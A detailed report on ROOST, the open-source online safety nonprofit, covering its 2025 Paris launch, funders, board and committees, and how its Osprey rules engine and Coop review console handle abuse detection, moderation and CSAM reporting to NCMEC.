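# ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools): its founding, leadership, tools and plans

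## Why ROOST was founded, and its launch in Paris in February 2025

ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, is a US nonprofit that builds and maintains free software for finding, reviewing and reporting abuse on online platforms. It grew out of a research project at Columbia University in New York and launched on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, with more than $27 million from technology companies and philanthropies. The software is mainly for small companies and public-interest organisations, which rarely have the money or engineers to write their own.

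### What trust and safety teams do

Any service that lets strangers post text, images or messages will attract spam, fraud, harassment and illegal material. Trust and safety is the industry's name for the work of keeping these off a service, and for the teams that do it. Betsy Masiello and Derek Slater, two technology policy consultants, concluded in the Atlantic Council's *Building Open Trust and Safety Tools* (2023) that the work is as much logistics as policy, based on workshops and interviews with about fifty practitioners. A team has to repeatedly find bad posts, decide what to do about them, record the decisions and tell the users.

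Platforms mostly use two techniques to detect harmful content automatically. Hash matching computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each upload and compares it with the fingerprints of known abusive material. Some kinds of hash also catch near-copies, such as cropped or resized pictures, but no hash can recognise new images. For new material, platforms use classifiers, which are models that estimate how likely content is to belong to a category such as hate speech. Classifiers can miss harmful content or flag harmless content, so platforms commonly use their scores to decide what a human moderator should look at.

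The most serious use of both techniques is against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes real and AI-generated images and video. Because the law restricts even possessing CSAM, a small company cannot simply collect examples and build its own database. It depends on bodies with special permission, chiefly the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which keeps a database of known material and receives platforms' reports through its CyberTipline.

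ROOST's software is open source, so anyone may read, use, change and share the code under a public licence. A service that is only free of charge gives users none of those rights, and the company that runs it can withdraw it. Some of ROOST's founders had seen the harm such a withdrawal can cause.

### Smyte, and the tools that companies kept rebuilding

Smyte was a San Francisco start-up that sold what it called "trust and safety as a service". Customers such as GoFundMe, Indiegogo and Zendesk connected their sites to Smyte, which scanned users' uploads for spam, harassment and other abuse. On 21 June 2018, Twitter announced that it was buying Smyte. Thirty minutes later it shut off customers' access, Casey Newton writes in Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* (2025), citing TechCrunch. Twitter had told TechCrunch that it had a transition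 plan, but customers disputed this, according to The Daily Swig's *Anti-abuse services said to have been terminated with no warning*. Twitter then admitted that it could have given them better notice. In its email to customers, it cited reasons to do with data collection.

Discord, the chat service, was among the customers and had to build its own safety systems from scratch. Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer and now chair of ROOST's board, told Platformer that Snap, Reddit and others had already built what Discord needed, but each company kept its version to itself. He recalled asking, "Why can't we have a common set of tools?"

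Masiello and Slater's first scan of market data for the Atlantic Council suggested that other companies had bought as many as a third of all trust and safety start-ups in the preceding decade. Not every purchase led to an abrupt shutdown like Smyte's, but a platform that relied on a small vendor ran a real risk of losing it, and the alternative was to write the software in-house. Juliet Shen, ROOST's first head of product, said that most of the engineers and product managers her team interviewed were frustrated at having to rebuild the same essential tools at every company they joined.

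There is also an economic argument that platforms will tend to spend less on preventing abuse than would be best for society, because much of the harm falls on users and other services. Masiello and Slater call this "essentially a market failure". Free software only partly corrects it, because it makes safety work cheaper but does not change the incentives of a company that doesn't want to do the work. That limit mattered in early 2025, when Newton had spent two years reporting on platforms that were laying off safety staff and Meta had just stopped using some of its automated detection.

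Shared tools already existed before ROOST. Microsoft's PhotoDNA checks images against known CSAM, and Google and Cloudflare also offered matching services. Meta had published the code for its Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, which fingerprints content, compares it with a list and triggers an action when it finds a match. Classifiers also appeared plentiful. Masiello and Slater searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, with a few dozen keywords and found more than five hundred libraries for classifying content.

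Practitioners told them that the classifiers were still of limited use. Nobody kept a trusted catalogue, it was hard to tell how well a model performed or how it had been trained, and every team had to adapt what it found. Practitioners also feared that whoever had released a tool would stop supporting it. The two consultants found very few open tools for the stages after detection. Those stages need a rules engine, which checks each event on a platform against written rules and triggers a label or an action, and a review console, where moderators see flagged content in queues and record their decisions. The widest gap in 2023 was therefore in these tools and in long-term maintenance, while open tools for matching known images were comparatively well developed.

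### From Columbia to Paris

Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA, 2024) traces the idea for ROOST to the task force that Masiello and Slater wrote for. Camille François, a Columbia scholar who became ROOST's president, was a founding member of the task force. The two consultants had recommended a permanent organisation to look after code that companies were willing to give away but unable to maintain. They reported in Techdirt's *To Foster Competition In Social Media* that Discord already wanted to release its rules engine and hoped someone would find a steward for it.

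Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, traces ROOST's origins to October 2023, when it published an open letter with François and Columbia shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Some governments and large laboratories were proposing limits on open-source AI, and the letter called openness "an antidote, not a poison" for AI safety. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* lists François as the first of 1,821 signatories. It is about access to AI models and does not mention moderation software. The letter brought together many of the people and groups that later supported ROOST, but ROOST's design is much closer to what Masiello and Slater had proposed four months earlier.

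Columbia took up that proposal in February 2024, when it announced a Trust and Safety Tooling Consortium at its Institute of Global Politics. The researchers were to survey existing tools and find out what platforms needed. Mozilla paid for part of the research with a small seed grant, according to Mozilla's *ROOST*. The intended outcome was a new nonprofit, with the working title "T&S Tooling Hub", that would distribute open tools to smaller companies.

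Mozilla and the same Columbia institute were meanwhile running a series of meetings on open AI, the Columbia Convenings. The first took place on 29 February 2024. The second, on openness and AI safety, is more directly relevant to ROOST. Its proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), place it in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, and Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024) gives the same date. François's *Launching ROOST* puts it in December, perhaps because Mozilla published the meeting's research agenda on 19 December. More than 45 researchers and practitioners attended, and they agreed that people who build on open AI models urgently needed open safety tools that work together. Mozilla credits the meeting with shaping some of ROOST's priorities.

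ROOST launched publicly on 10 February 2025, the day after a reception in Paris. It then left its incubator. Columbia SIPA (2025) described it as an independent nonprofit that would continue to work closely with the university.

### The promises, and the decision to leave rules to platforms

On launch day, ROOST promised in *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) to provide free tools to detect, review and report child sexual abuse material (CSAM), safety systems that use large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and easier access to basic safety technology. Its engineers would help organisations install the tools. Newton gives a more concrete list in Platformer, which includes software for finding, removing and reporting CSAM, classifiers for harms in several media, and infrastructure such as consoles for moderators. Roblox, the games platform,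 had already contributed an open model that detects abuse, racism and sexual content in audio clips.

The consoles were to have "wellness features", because moderators spend their days looking at the worst of what people upload. Newton does not describe these features, but practitioners had told Masiello and Slater about a common measure. The console shows a violent image blurred and in greyscale, and the moderator can often decide without seeing more.

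ROOST left each platform to write its own content rules, an approach Shen has since described as "tools for your rules" in AT Protocol's *Off Protocol Episode 9*. This was partly for practical reasons. Many companies can share the software that runs a queue of flagged posts, because it works in much the same way whether the posts are hate speech or adverts for counterfeit watches. A hate speech detector is harder to share because it has somebody's definition of hate speech built into it. The approach also suited the political climate when ROOST launched, as Newton saw the very idea of content moderation as "under deep suspicion" at the time. Critics of earlier joint efforts had also warned of "content cartels", in which a shared database quietly becomes the standard for what everyone removes.

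A console or a rules engine is easy to separate from the rules a platform enforces with it. A classifier is much harder to separate, because a platform that uses it also adopts the judgements of whoever picked and labelled the training examples. Masiello and Slater observe that even a profanity filter may serve some vulnerable communities worse than others. CSAM is the easiest case because it is illegal everywhere, so it is a sensible place for a new organisation to begin.

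### How far the comparison with cybersecurity holds

ROOST's supporters often argue from the history of computer security. According to Platformer, most companies built their own defences in the 1980s and early 1990s. Then they gained access to Linux, the free operating system, and to open-source security programs such as Snort, which detects network intrusions, and OpenSSL, which encrypts data sent over the internet. Attackers could read the code too, but so many other people were reading it that flaws were found and fixed faster. Because the programs cost nothing, more companies protected themselves.

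Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the principle behind this to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. They concede that hiding a well-made design may give an attacker more work, but relying on concealment breeds false confidence and keeps out people who might have spotted a mistake. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says openness improves security only if people really do study the code and its developers fix bugs promptly. Neglected code can do wide damage. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, gives the example of log4j, a logging program used in a great deal of commercial software, where a small pool of developers carried the responsibility for a flaw that affected companies everywhere.

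In *Open by Design*, Bertucio argues on ROOST's behalf that the code alone does not give abusers what they need to evade its tools. The tools detect, label and route content, but the signals a platform watches and the logic it uses to make decisions stay private. This is close to Kerckhoffs's reasoning, with the platform's rules in place of the secret key, and it is convincing for a rules engine or a console. A spammer who has read all of a rules engine's code still does not know that a particular site blocks new accounts after their fifth link.

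It works less well for detection. A published classifier contains much of the decision logic, so an abuser can run a copy privately and alter a post until it passes. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, that publishing safety classifiers helps attackers as well as defenders. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that there might be some short-term pain, but expected shared defences to become hard to get around in the long run. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that determined attackers get through anyway, so an open classifier is still worth having against the less determined. Trager's reply seems stronger for moderation, where much of the daily abuse is careless or opportunistic, but it does little to address the risk from organised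 offenders, who are the most likely to download a model and practise on it.

The comparison is also weaker because detection tools need continual revision. Repairing a hole in OpenSSL closes it for everyone who installs the update, but spammers and abusers reword or re-encode their material and come back, so a tool that nobody revises loses its value. As Masiello and Slater wrote for the Atlantic Council, "Nothing in T&S is 'set and forget'". If anything, this strengthens the case for a funded organisation with its own engineers over a one-off release of code, but it also means that ROOST took on a permanent expense when it promised to maintain its tools.

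### Absent platforms and other reservations

Newton found the list of partners impressive but thought it notable how many social platforms were missing, "Meta, Reddit, and Snap among them". Smith had named two of those three as companies that had already built what Discord lacked. Meta's absence mattered less than it might have, because the code for its Hasher-Matcher-Actioner was public anyway. Fatima Faisal Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, wrote that without the big platforms ROOST might fail to set standards for the whole field, which could lead to more fragmentation. She thought holdouts might join once early users could show a benefit.

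Khan also doubted that free code would be enough for the smallest organisations, which may have nobody who can adapt it and must still write and maintain their own content rules. She suggested training, grants or dedicated technical support. Her article is mostly sympathetic. Its publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed that it receives grants from the Knight Foundation, one of ROOST's founding partners.

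The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, joined as a partner, but Givens, Ruane and Bhatia warned in *CDT Celebrates the Launch of the Open Source Tooling Initiative ROOST* that open tools make moderation easier without making it less prone to error. Automated systems misread sarcasm, nuance and context. If ROOST succeeds, more platforms will use such systems and more users will be affected by their mistakes, so the three wanted civil society groups and outside experts to help examine the tools.

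In Tech.eu's *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit*, Amanda Brock, head of the British open-source association OpenUK, went further than ROOST itself by presenting open tools as an alternative to regulation. She called the European Union's AI Act "cumbersome and complex". Bluesky, a social network and one of ROOST's launch partners, wanted open tools for nearly the opposite reason, because they would help small companies comply with existing rules.

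## Who pays for ROOST and who runs it

ROOST started with money and gifts in kind from nine founding partners. Four are technology companies (Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox), four are philanthropic organisations (the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, AI Collaborative and Project Liberty Institute), and the ninth is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Employees of some backers also sit on ROOST's governing bodies, so its independence from them is open to question.

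### How much money ROOST has

On launch day, ROOST said it had raised more than $27 million for its first four years. François put the sum at $28 million in her letter thanking supporters, and Columbia SIPA put it at "over $28 million". In June 2025, in a review of its first 100 days, ROOST reported a total of $28.5 million "in funding and in-kind contributions" (gifts other than money, such as software or staff time).

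ROOST did not explain the difference in any of these statements. The simplest explanation is that the launch figure covered only cash and the June figure also included the value of donated goods and services, but a late pledge or rounding would also explain it. Spread evenly over four years, the total is between $6.75 million and about $7.1 million a year. If the four years began at launch, they end in early 2029.

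ROOST gave no breakdown by donor either, but one grant is public. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) lists $1 million for the "Trust & Safety Tooling Hub", ROOST's working title at Columbia. That is less than 4% of the launch total. ROOST is not among the 149 grants in the foundation's *As the World Races to Accelerate AI*, which covers 2025. The $1 million may have been meant to last several years, or it may have been a one-off grant.

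Three of ROOST's nine founding partners were already paying for the research at Columbia about a year before the launch. The Hewlett Foundation's *Global Impact* (2023) records a $2.9 million grant in July 2023 to set up the Future of Online Trust and Safety Fund, a pooled fund that the charity Global Impact administers. The fund then supported Columbia's tooling consortium and its wider trust and safety programme. According to the Institute of Global Politics, the contributors were Hewlett, the McGovern Foundation, Omidyar Network, Google and Discord.

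Philanthropic donors also paid for the purchase of Cove, the commercial product that ROOST turned into its review console, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). ROOST did not name the donors or give the price, so it is unclear whether this money was part of the original $28.5 million. No headline on ROOST's blog up to mid-November 2026 announces a second general round of funding.

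ROOST is a US 501(c)(3) public charity with the employer identification number 33-3305434. Such charities file yearly returns that show their income, spending and senior staff pay. The law lets them withhold donors' names from the public copy, so ROOST's returns may not reveal how much each company gave.

### What the backers contribute

Besides promising money, the companies agreed to use ROOST's tools and contribute code back, Platformer reported at the launch. Discord has since given ROOST its rules engine, Osprey, and OpenAI has released open-weight safety models with ROOST's help. Roblox promised to keep publishing its own safety models. François said Google had committed to making child safety technology easier for smaller companies to use, building on its existing Content Safety API.

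Roblox has been the most explicit about its motives. It explained in *Becoming a founding partner of open source initiative key to online safety* (2025) that its automated systems check more than four billion text messages a day, but that it has little power to protect its users once they move to another service. Roblox therefore gains something when other services improve their moderation, even if it never uses ROOST's software.

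Schmidt provided staff and early funding. François wrote that Mark Greaves and his team worked with Columbia to turn a research project into a nonprofit within a few months. The Knight Foundation had spent heavily on research into how companies manage content and wanted the findings put to practical use. Project Liberty Institute promotes decentralised online services, which need moderation tools they can run themselves. Martin Tisné, who leads AI Collaborative, was also an envoy for the Paris summit, where the French government presented ROOST as a key outcome.

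A ROOST "founding partner" is not necessarily a donor. By March 2026, ROOST's *Who we work with* listed ten founding partners. ROOST had replaced Schmidt on the list with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which he chairs, and had added Columbia's Institute of Global Politics.

A second group of 17 organisations joined as launch partners, including Mozilla, Bluesky, the Wikimedia Foundation, Hugging Face, Microsoft, GitHub, Zoom and Match Group. In the letter, François thanks them mainly for their expertise and plans to work together. Wikimedia, for example, intended to develop some of the tools with ROOST, and the Rescue Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst planned free software for child safety teams and investigators. Cinder, which sells moderation software, expected to use ROOST's components and contribute to them. Its founders argued that cybersecurity has room for both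 paid software and free alternatives.

### The executives and a very small staff

François has remained a professor of practice at Columbia while leading ROOST. She was previously a principal researcher at Google, a senior director at the games company Niantic and chief innovation officer at Graphika, which analyses online networks, according to ROOST's *Meet Our Team*. She also investigated information operations for the US Senate's intelligence committee.

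Juliet Shen, the head of product, has spent about a decade building moderation systems. She was Snapchat's first product manager for trust and safety, led Grindr's trust and safety product team and worked on abuse detection at Google. She also helped launch Lantern, a programme through which companies share warning signs of child abuse with each other. François credits her and Eli Sugarman, now of the Hewlett Foundation, with making ROOST's launch possible.

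In July 2025 ROOST hired two executives with experience its founders had less of. Anne Bertucio, the chief operating officer, had run the Google office that releases and supports the company's open-source projects and had written Google's policy on disclosing security flaws. That experience is useful because ROOST promises to maintain other people's code. Vinay Rao, the chief technology officer, had headed safeguards at the AI company Anthropic and led safety teams at YouTube, Stripe and Airbnb. Rao observed that even established companies tend to build safety systems in a hurry, in response to a recent or imminent risk.

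Rao may no longer be in the post. ROOST's *Meet Our Team* listed him and his title directly after Shen in June 2026, but no longer did by early November. ROOST's blog headlines through mid-November mention neither a departure nor a successor.

The June list had only five staff members: François, Bertucio, Shen, Rao and Cassidy James Blaede, who manages the community of outside contributors. At its launch, ROOST had promised hands-on help with its tools. In May 2026, fifteen months later, it acknowledged on its public roadmap that it had not yet hired any full-time engineers for its development team. It may have used contractors, and it said it had received many contributions from outsiders. By November more than 50 people had contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews to Coop, its review console.

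Five people are unlikely to cost $7 million a year. ROOST may have saved money for later years or paid contractors, or it may be receiving its pledges in instalments, and donated work may make up much of the total. The shortage of engineers affects its plans. ROOST bases its release dates on assumptions about the size of its team, and it makes some later features conditional on "sustained resourcing and team growth". New people on the November team page include a product manager, a marketing manager and a head of special projects whose work includes fundraising. ROOST was advertising for engineers in May but has not prominently announced hiring any.

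### The board

Clint Smith of Discord has led ROOST's board from the start, at first with Sugarman as vice-chair. Ten months later, on 22 December 2025, François named seven more directors in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*. They would oversee long-term strategy and help keep the organisation independent. By June 2026 the board had ten members, including François, with Smith and Sugarman as co-chairs.

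| Director | Position outside ROOST | Connection to ROOST's backers |
|---|---|---|
| Clint Smith, co-chair | Chief legal officer, Discord | Works for a founding partner |
| Eli Sugarman, co-chair | Director of special projects, Hewlett Foundation | Hewlett helped fund the Columbia research |
| Camille François | Professor of practice, Columbia | Columbia's Institute of Global Politics is a founding partner |
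| Vincent Courson | Child safety leader, Google | Works for a founding partner |
| Mark Surman | President, Mozilla | Mozilla is a launch partner |
| Audrey Tang | Taiwan's first digital affairs minister | François's launch letter thanks Tang alongside Project Liberty Institute's team |
| Megan Smith | Former US chief technology officer | Former vice-president at Google |
| Jamil Jaffer | Venture partner, Paladin Capital | None stated; Paladin invests in trust and safety companies |
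| Angela Lungati | Executive director of Ushahidi, an open-source nonprofit | None stated |
| Niki Christoff | Communications strategist | None stated |

ROOST added three directors in the second half of 2026. One is Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who runs the Philippine news site Rappler. She brings the perspective of a publisher outside the large platforms. She is also a professor at Columbia, where she has led the technology programme at the Institute of Global Politics with François, ROOST's president, so she is less independent of François than of the corporate donors.

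### The Technical Design Committee

ROOST originally planned to have a Technical Advisory Committee. François announced in February 2025 that its co-chairs would be Chris DiBona, who had advised ROOST on technical matters before the launch, and a representative of Roblox. In June, ROOST still described the committee as a group of engineers who would help shape the organisation's "engineering design, principles and philosophy".

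The body that ROOST set up in December 2025 is called the Technical Design Committee and has a somewhat more practical job. Shen presented it, along with a draft roadmap, in *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee*. Its members serve for 18 months, help ROOST with major technical decisions, assess its development plans and try to anticipate how abuse will change. Shen describes a guiding role and does not say whether the committee can overrule ROOST's staff. Roblox still had one of the co-chairs, Naren Koneru, who leads the company's safety engineering. The other was Rao, then ROOST's technology chief. DiBona was not a member.

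The six remaining members had worked on different problems. Hailey Elizabeth was the technical lead for trust and safety engineering at Bluesky, and Sam Toizer led safety products at OpenAI. Tom Thorley of GitHub had earlier built a database through which companies share hashes of terrorist material. Shu Lei had spent ten years on safety systems for Google's adverts and YouTube, and Tim Pepper had worked on open-source software for almost thirty years.

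Rebecca Portnoff was the sixth. She is a vice-president at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child safety technology, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff*. She now leads a ROOST study of tools for detecting CSAM.

Two of the eight members worked for founding partners when the committee began. By June 2026 three did, because Elizabeth had moved from Bluesky to Discord.

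### How independent ROOST is from its funders

Employees of the corporate founding partners hold two of the ten board seats on the June list and three of the eight committee seats. They are a minority on both bodies, but Discord's chief legal officer co-chairs the board and Roblox's safety engineering lead co-chairs the committee. Discord has the strongest position. It has given money and Osprey, one of the two main programs, has a seat on each body, and runs the kind of large platform for which it first built Osprey.

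A funder can influence an organisation like ROOST without censoring anything, by affecting which features its few developers have time to build. A large platform needs different features from a forum with two volunteer moderators. ROOST learned what to improve in Osprey in 2026 by watching analysts work at Discord, a founding donor, and Bluesky, a launch partner. The resulting plan does not look like favouritism, as one of the main improvements will let people write rules without editing code, which should help small teams most.

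François has responded to such concerns by saying that ROOST "is not a corporate membership organization", in which companies pay dues and usually get a say in choosing the leadership. As a charity, ROOST must serve the public, and its founders include philanthropies as well as companies. But charity law does not bar donors' employees from the board. When François announced the directors, the announcement covered what they would do but not how ROOST chooses them or what happens when a decision affects a director's employer. The issue extends beyond the founding partners, because an investor in trust and safety companies, such as Jaffer, could gain or lose from what ROOST decides to give away.

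The outside organisations best placed to scrutinise ROOST share some of its funders. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which had called for independent scrutiny of ROOST's tools, received $300,000 from the McGovern Foundation in 2024 and $500,000 in 2025 for its work on AI governance. The foundation also gave Thorn $350,000 and then $400,000 for work on AI-generated CSAM. Such overlaps are common in a small field with few donors and are not evidence of undue influence, but they make disinterested critics harder to find.

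ROOST's public code and roadmap offer stronger protection than its choice of directors. Outsiders can see which features it has prioritized, object publicly and propose changes. If Discord or Google pushed the software in a direction that other users disliked, those users could develop the existing code separately, although that right is of little use to a platform without engineers.

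## Osprey and Coop: how the two main tools work and who uses them

ROOST divides safety work into four functions: detection, investigation, review and enforcement. In *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, a talk at a Brussels developers' conference in February 2026, Blaede and Bertucio explained them with an imaginary world in which cats are evil. Detection finds photos and discussions of cats. Investigation looks for patterns, such as a group of accounts that all link to the same cat site. In review, someone who knows the cat policy examines flagged posts and borderline cases. Enforcement suspends or bans accounts and reports them to the authorities.

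Osprey, the rules engine, is mainly for detection and investigation, and Coop, the review console, is for review and enforcement. Their roles overlap, because Osprey can reject a login by itself and Coop's own rules can act on a post before any moderator sees it. In *Meet Coop V.0*, ROOST expected most platforms to start with Coop and add Osprey once they had to deal with banned users coming back or accounts working together. The two programs still ran separately in June 2026. ROOST wants to show moderators in Coop what Osprey has flagged and to use their decisions to improve Osprey's rules.

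### Osprey: from an event to a label

ROOST announced Osprey and Coop on 21 July 2025. It released a first version of Osprey's code that October and version 1.0 around the end of January 2026, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*. ROOST distributes Osprey under the open-source Apache 2 licence.

Miller and Ayu wrote in *Osprey*, a post on Discord's blog, that Discord had built the tool around its own internal systems and that five engineers needed months to separate it from them. Discord did not release its full set of rules or the components most closely tied to its databases, including a service that keeps counts. This was a real gap for new users, because spam detection often depends on how many times an account has done something. Discord said it planned an open version of the service.

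A platform sends Osprey an event, such as a login attempt or a new post, as a short structured record that might contain an account number, an email address and an IP address. Osprey extracts the fields its rules use and applies the rules to them. Safety teams write these rules in a simplified, Python-based language that Discord's engineers named SML, for "Some Made-up Language".

In one of Miller and Ayu's examples, a rule compares the email address in an event with a known spammer's. If the two match, Osprey labels the account "spammer" and can also return the verdict "reject". The platform can wait for the verdict before it lets the user in, or it can send events in the background and act on the results later. The label stays with the account. A rule can also call other software, for instance to fetch a score from the platform's own model for spotting spam links.

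Osprey sends the results to a database, which analysts search from a query screen. The screen lists the matching events and charts them over time, and clicking an account shows its history and labels. An analyst who notices a sudden rise in display-name changes can look at the accounts responsible, work out what they have in common and write a rule to catch similar accounts in future.

In its May 2026 roadmap, ROOST said Osprey could handle around 100 million events a day, or about 1,160 a second, while evaluating thousands of rules. Miller and Ayu reported a larger load at Discord in December 2025, about 400 million events a day, or roughly 4,600 a second. Discord had 2,288 rules, and an average event triggered about 500 of them.

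### What Bluesky changed

Bluesky's previous rules engine, AutoMod, had no interface for analysts, and its rules were part of the program's code. Analysts who spotted a new kind of abuse had to ask an engineer to write the rule. They investigated using other companies' products, which limited the fields they could search. Chang described what happened after Bluesky switched to Osprey in *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, a case study ROOST published in February 2026.

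Osprey was handling more than 45 million events a day for Bluesky, with peaks above 5,900 a second, about eleven times the average rate. It triggered over 100,000 enforcement actions a day. The team was writing 22 rules a month, up from 13. Early estimates put the saving on data storage at about 70%, or $70,000 a year.

One rule for catching T-shirt sellers who spam labels an account as a spammer if it is new, comes from a country on a high-risk list and uses a known spam domain. The rule is about 20 lines long, and Chang says colleagues who have never programmed can understand it. It also treats new users differently depending on where they are, the kind of choice ROOST leaves to each platform.

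The case study is good evidence that Osprey works at this scale and costs Bluesky less. It is weaker evidence that users are safer, because Chang doesn't give an error rate for the 100,000 daily actions or say how much spam still gets through. The number of rules may also have increased because Bluesky grew from about 15 million users to 39 million between November 2024 and September 2025, which probably gave its analysts more abuse to write rules about.

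Chang credits Osprey with letting analysts create rules independently, but in version 1.0 they still had to edit code to put a rule into use. ROOST acknowledged in May that every change required a pull request, a proposed code edit submitted through GitHub. This slowed analysts who were not used to working that way.

Version 1.1.0 of Osprey, released in July 2026, lets investigators see which rules are active without reading the source code, and it records every rule evaluation. An experimental screen for drafting rules was to follow, but Shen wrote in *Osprey 1.1.0* that a draft would take effect only after someone had merged it into the code. ROOST's roadmap for the second half of 2026 still lists code-free rule management as current work.

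ROOST also planned a "shadow mode" that would let a team test a rule before it affects anyone. This may matter more than an easier editor for a platform that takes 100,000 automated actions a day.

### Coop and the purchase of Cove

Coop began as commercial moderation software run by Cove, a start-up whose customers included Notion, which makes an app for notes and documents. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 to make it open source, with free legal help from the law firm Perkins Coie, according to ROOST (2025). ROOST believes it is the first independent nonprofit to buy a start-up's technology for this purpose.

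The code was not ready to give away, because Cove had designed it to run as a service for many customers. The code also relied on Amazon's cloud and on Snowflake, a commercial data warehouse. ROOST spent several months replacing the Amazon services, adding support for free databases and adapting the system so a single organisation could host it. ROOST also had to write a manual for people who had never seen the code.

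ROOST released the first public version of Coop, v0, in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes simpler installation, rewritten documentation and a settings screen for options that administrators previously had to change directly in the database.

On 9 November 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry of more than 250 open projects, which also includes Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap. Governments, UN agencies and funders use the registry to find technology they can adopt. The alliance checks each project's licensing, ownership, documentation and privacy, and whether it is designed to avoid harm. Its approval should make Coop easier for a public body to choose, but the review does not test how accurately Coop finds abuse.

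### How a case moves through Coop

A platform can send Coop new content or reports from users. Coop runs new content through automatic rules, which can act on it at once or pass it to a moderator, and sends users' reports to moderators. The rules can combine scores from outside classifiers with lists of banned words, and Coop can recognise disguised spellings, such as "h3||0" for "hello".

Cases wait in queues, which a platform might organise by type of harm or by urgency. When moderators open a case, they see the content, the user's history, related reports, any classifier scores and the platform's written policy on one screen. They can close the case, move it to another queue or choose one of the actions the platform has set up, such as deleting a post. They can also leave comments for colleagues, which neither the reported user nor the person who complained can see. Coop then sends the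 decision to the platform, whose own software carries it out.

Coop can show images in greyscale, blur them to an adjustable degree and mute videos by default. The organisation sets the minimum protection, and individual moderators can adjust the settings. Shen also wants to add a small Tetris-style game, because playing such games may reduce the mental strain of the work.

Coop records every decision, whether a person or a rule made it, so a team can later check who removed a post and under which policy. Appeals have their own review process. Coop does not yet have a built-in way to check moderators' work, for example by having a second person review a sample of decisions. ROOST found that many teams still did such checks in spreadsheets.

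### From a matched image to a report

US law requires online services to report CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline. According to ROOST's roadmap, more than 8% of the technology industry's reports in 2024 contained too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence happened or which police agency should investigate.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* blames poor reports partly on executives who will not spare engineers to make sure the fields are filled in correctly. Staff turnover and a lack of written guidance add to the problem, especially at platforms that report rarely. Coop could help those platforms most. NCMEC's *Briefly* calls for laws that would encourage companies to include details about the user and the child.

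A platform has to register with NCMEC and obtain credentials for sending reports and receiving hashes before it can use Coop for this work. Coop matches hashes through Meta's Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, which ROOST now helps maintain. Hasher-Matcher-Actioner keeps a local copy of NCMEC's hashes and checks for new ones every five minutes by default.

Suppose a user uploads a known abusive image. The platform sends it to Coop, the matching program finds its hash on NCMEC's list, and a rule sends the case to a restricted queue. Only administrators, moderation managers and child safety moderators can open this queue. Coop adds the user's other images and videos to the case so the moderator can assess them together. The moderator classifies each file and selects the type of incident, and can mark the report as urgent if a child is being abused now. Coop sends nothing to NCMEC until the moderator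 submits the report.

ROOST's *NCMEC CyberTipline* sets out what happens next:

1. Coop asks the platform's systems for the user's email addresses, screen name and IP addresses.
2. It combines these with the moderator's findings and sends the report to NCMEC, which returns a report number.
3. It uploads the images and any supporting files. If the case arose in private messages, it uploads the conversation too.
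4. It completes the report, saves a copy and can alert the platform to preserve the user's data.

The platform, not Coop, has to preserve that data, and a 2024 law extended the retention period to one year. If a submission fails because of a network fault, Coop retries it up to ten times.

The quality of the report depends heavily on the first step. Each platform has to build the connection that supplies the user's details, but this connection is optional in Coop. Without it, a report may contain little more than an account number and the information the platform had already sent with the image. A platform that installs Coop carelessly could therefore send NCMEC the kind of report it cannot use. Version 1.0 made it easier to include IP addresses, and ROOST still lists more complete reports among its next tasks.

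A new installation sends its reports to NCMEC's test system, which discards them, until the operator changes a setting. This prevents false reports while a team learns the software, but a team that forgets to change the setting could believe it is reporting abuse when it isn't.

For images that are not on NCMEC's list, Coop can use a Google classifier and send likely abuse to the same queue.

### What the adoption figures measure

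The most detailed account of Coop in use is ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), about a messaging app with six moderators. Kyodo pays $260 a month to run Coop, all of it for servers and related services. This excludes the time its engineers spent on installation and upkeep. ROOST says $260 is 60% less than unnamed "other alternatives", which would put them at about $650. In an interview with Garnett in *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, Shen said the bill in June was still below $200.

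Kyodo sent NCMEC 19 reports in its first two weeks with Coop. ROOST says these threats "would have otherwise gone undetected", but it does not say how many Kyodo had been finding before. Kyodo must have been catching some already, because it used to file reports by hand. The 19 reports do show that a small team can get the whole process working, and Kyodo's chief executive was especially relieved to stop filing by hand. ROOST also arranged a working session between Kyodo and NCMEC to improve the reports, which is more help than most users of free software can expect.

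ROOST has also reported a 95% saving at an unnamed organisation that serves tens of millions of users. In June it said the figure was the organisation's own estimate of the saving in its annual spending on safety tools. By November, ROOST was describing it as a cut in "the safety team's costs", which would normally include salaries. The June version is more believable, since replacing an expensive subscription with free software could plausibly save that much on tools. Outsiders cannot check either version without the organisation's name or its earlier bill.

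Notion was an early user of Cove and has stayed with Coop, according to ROOST. Notion's public praise dates from July 2025, before Coop's release, and is about its results with Cove. Osprey's named users are Discord, Bluesky and Matrix, an open messaging network.

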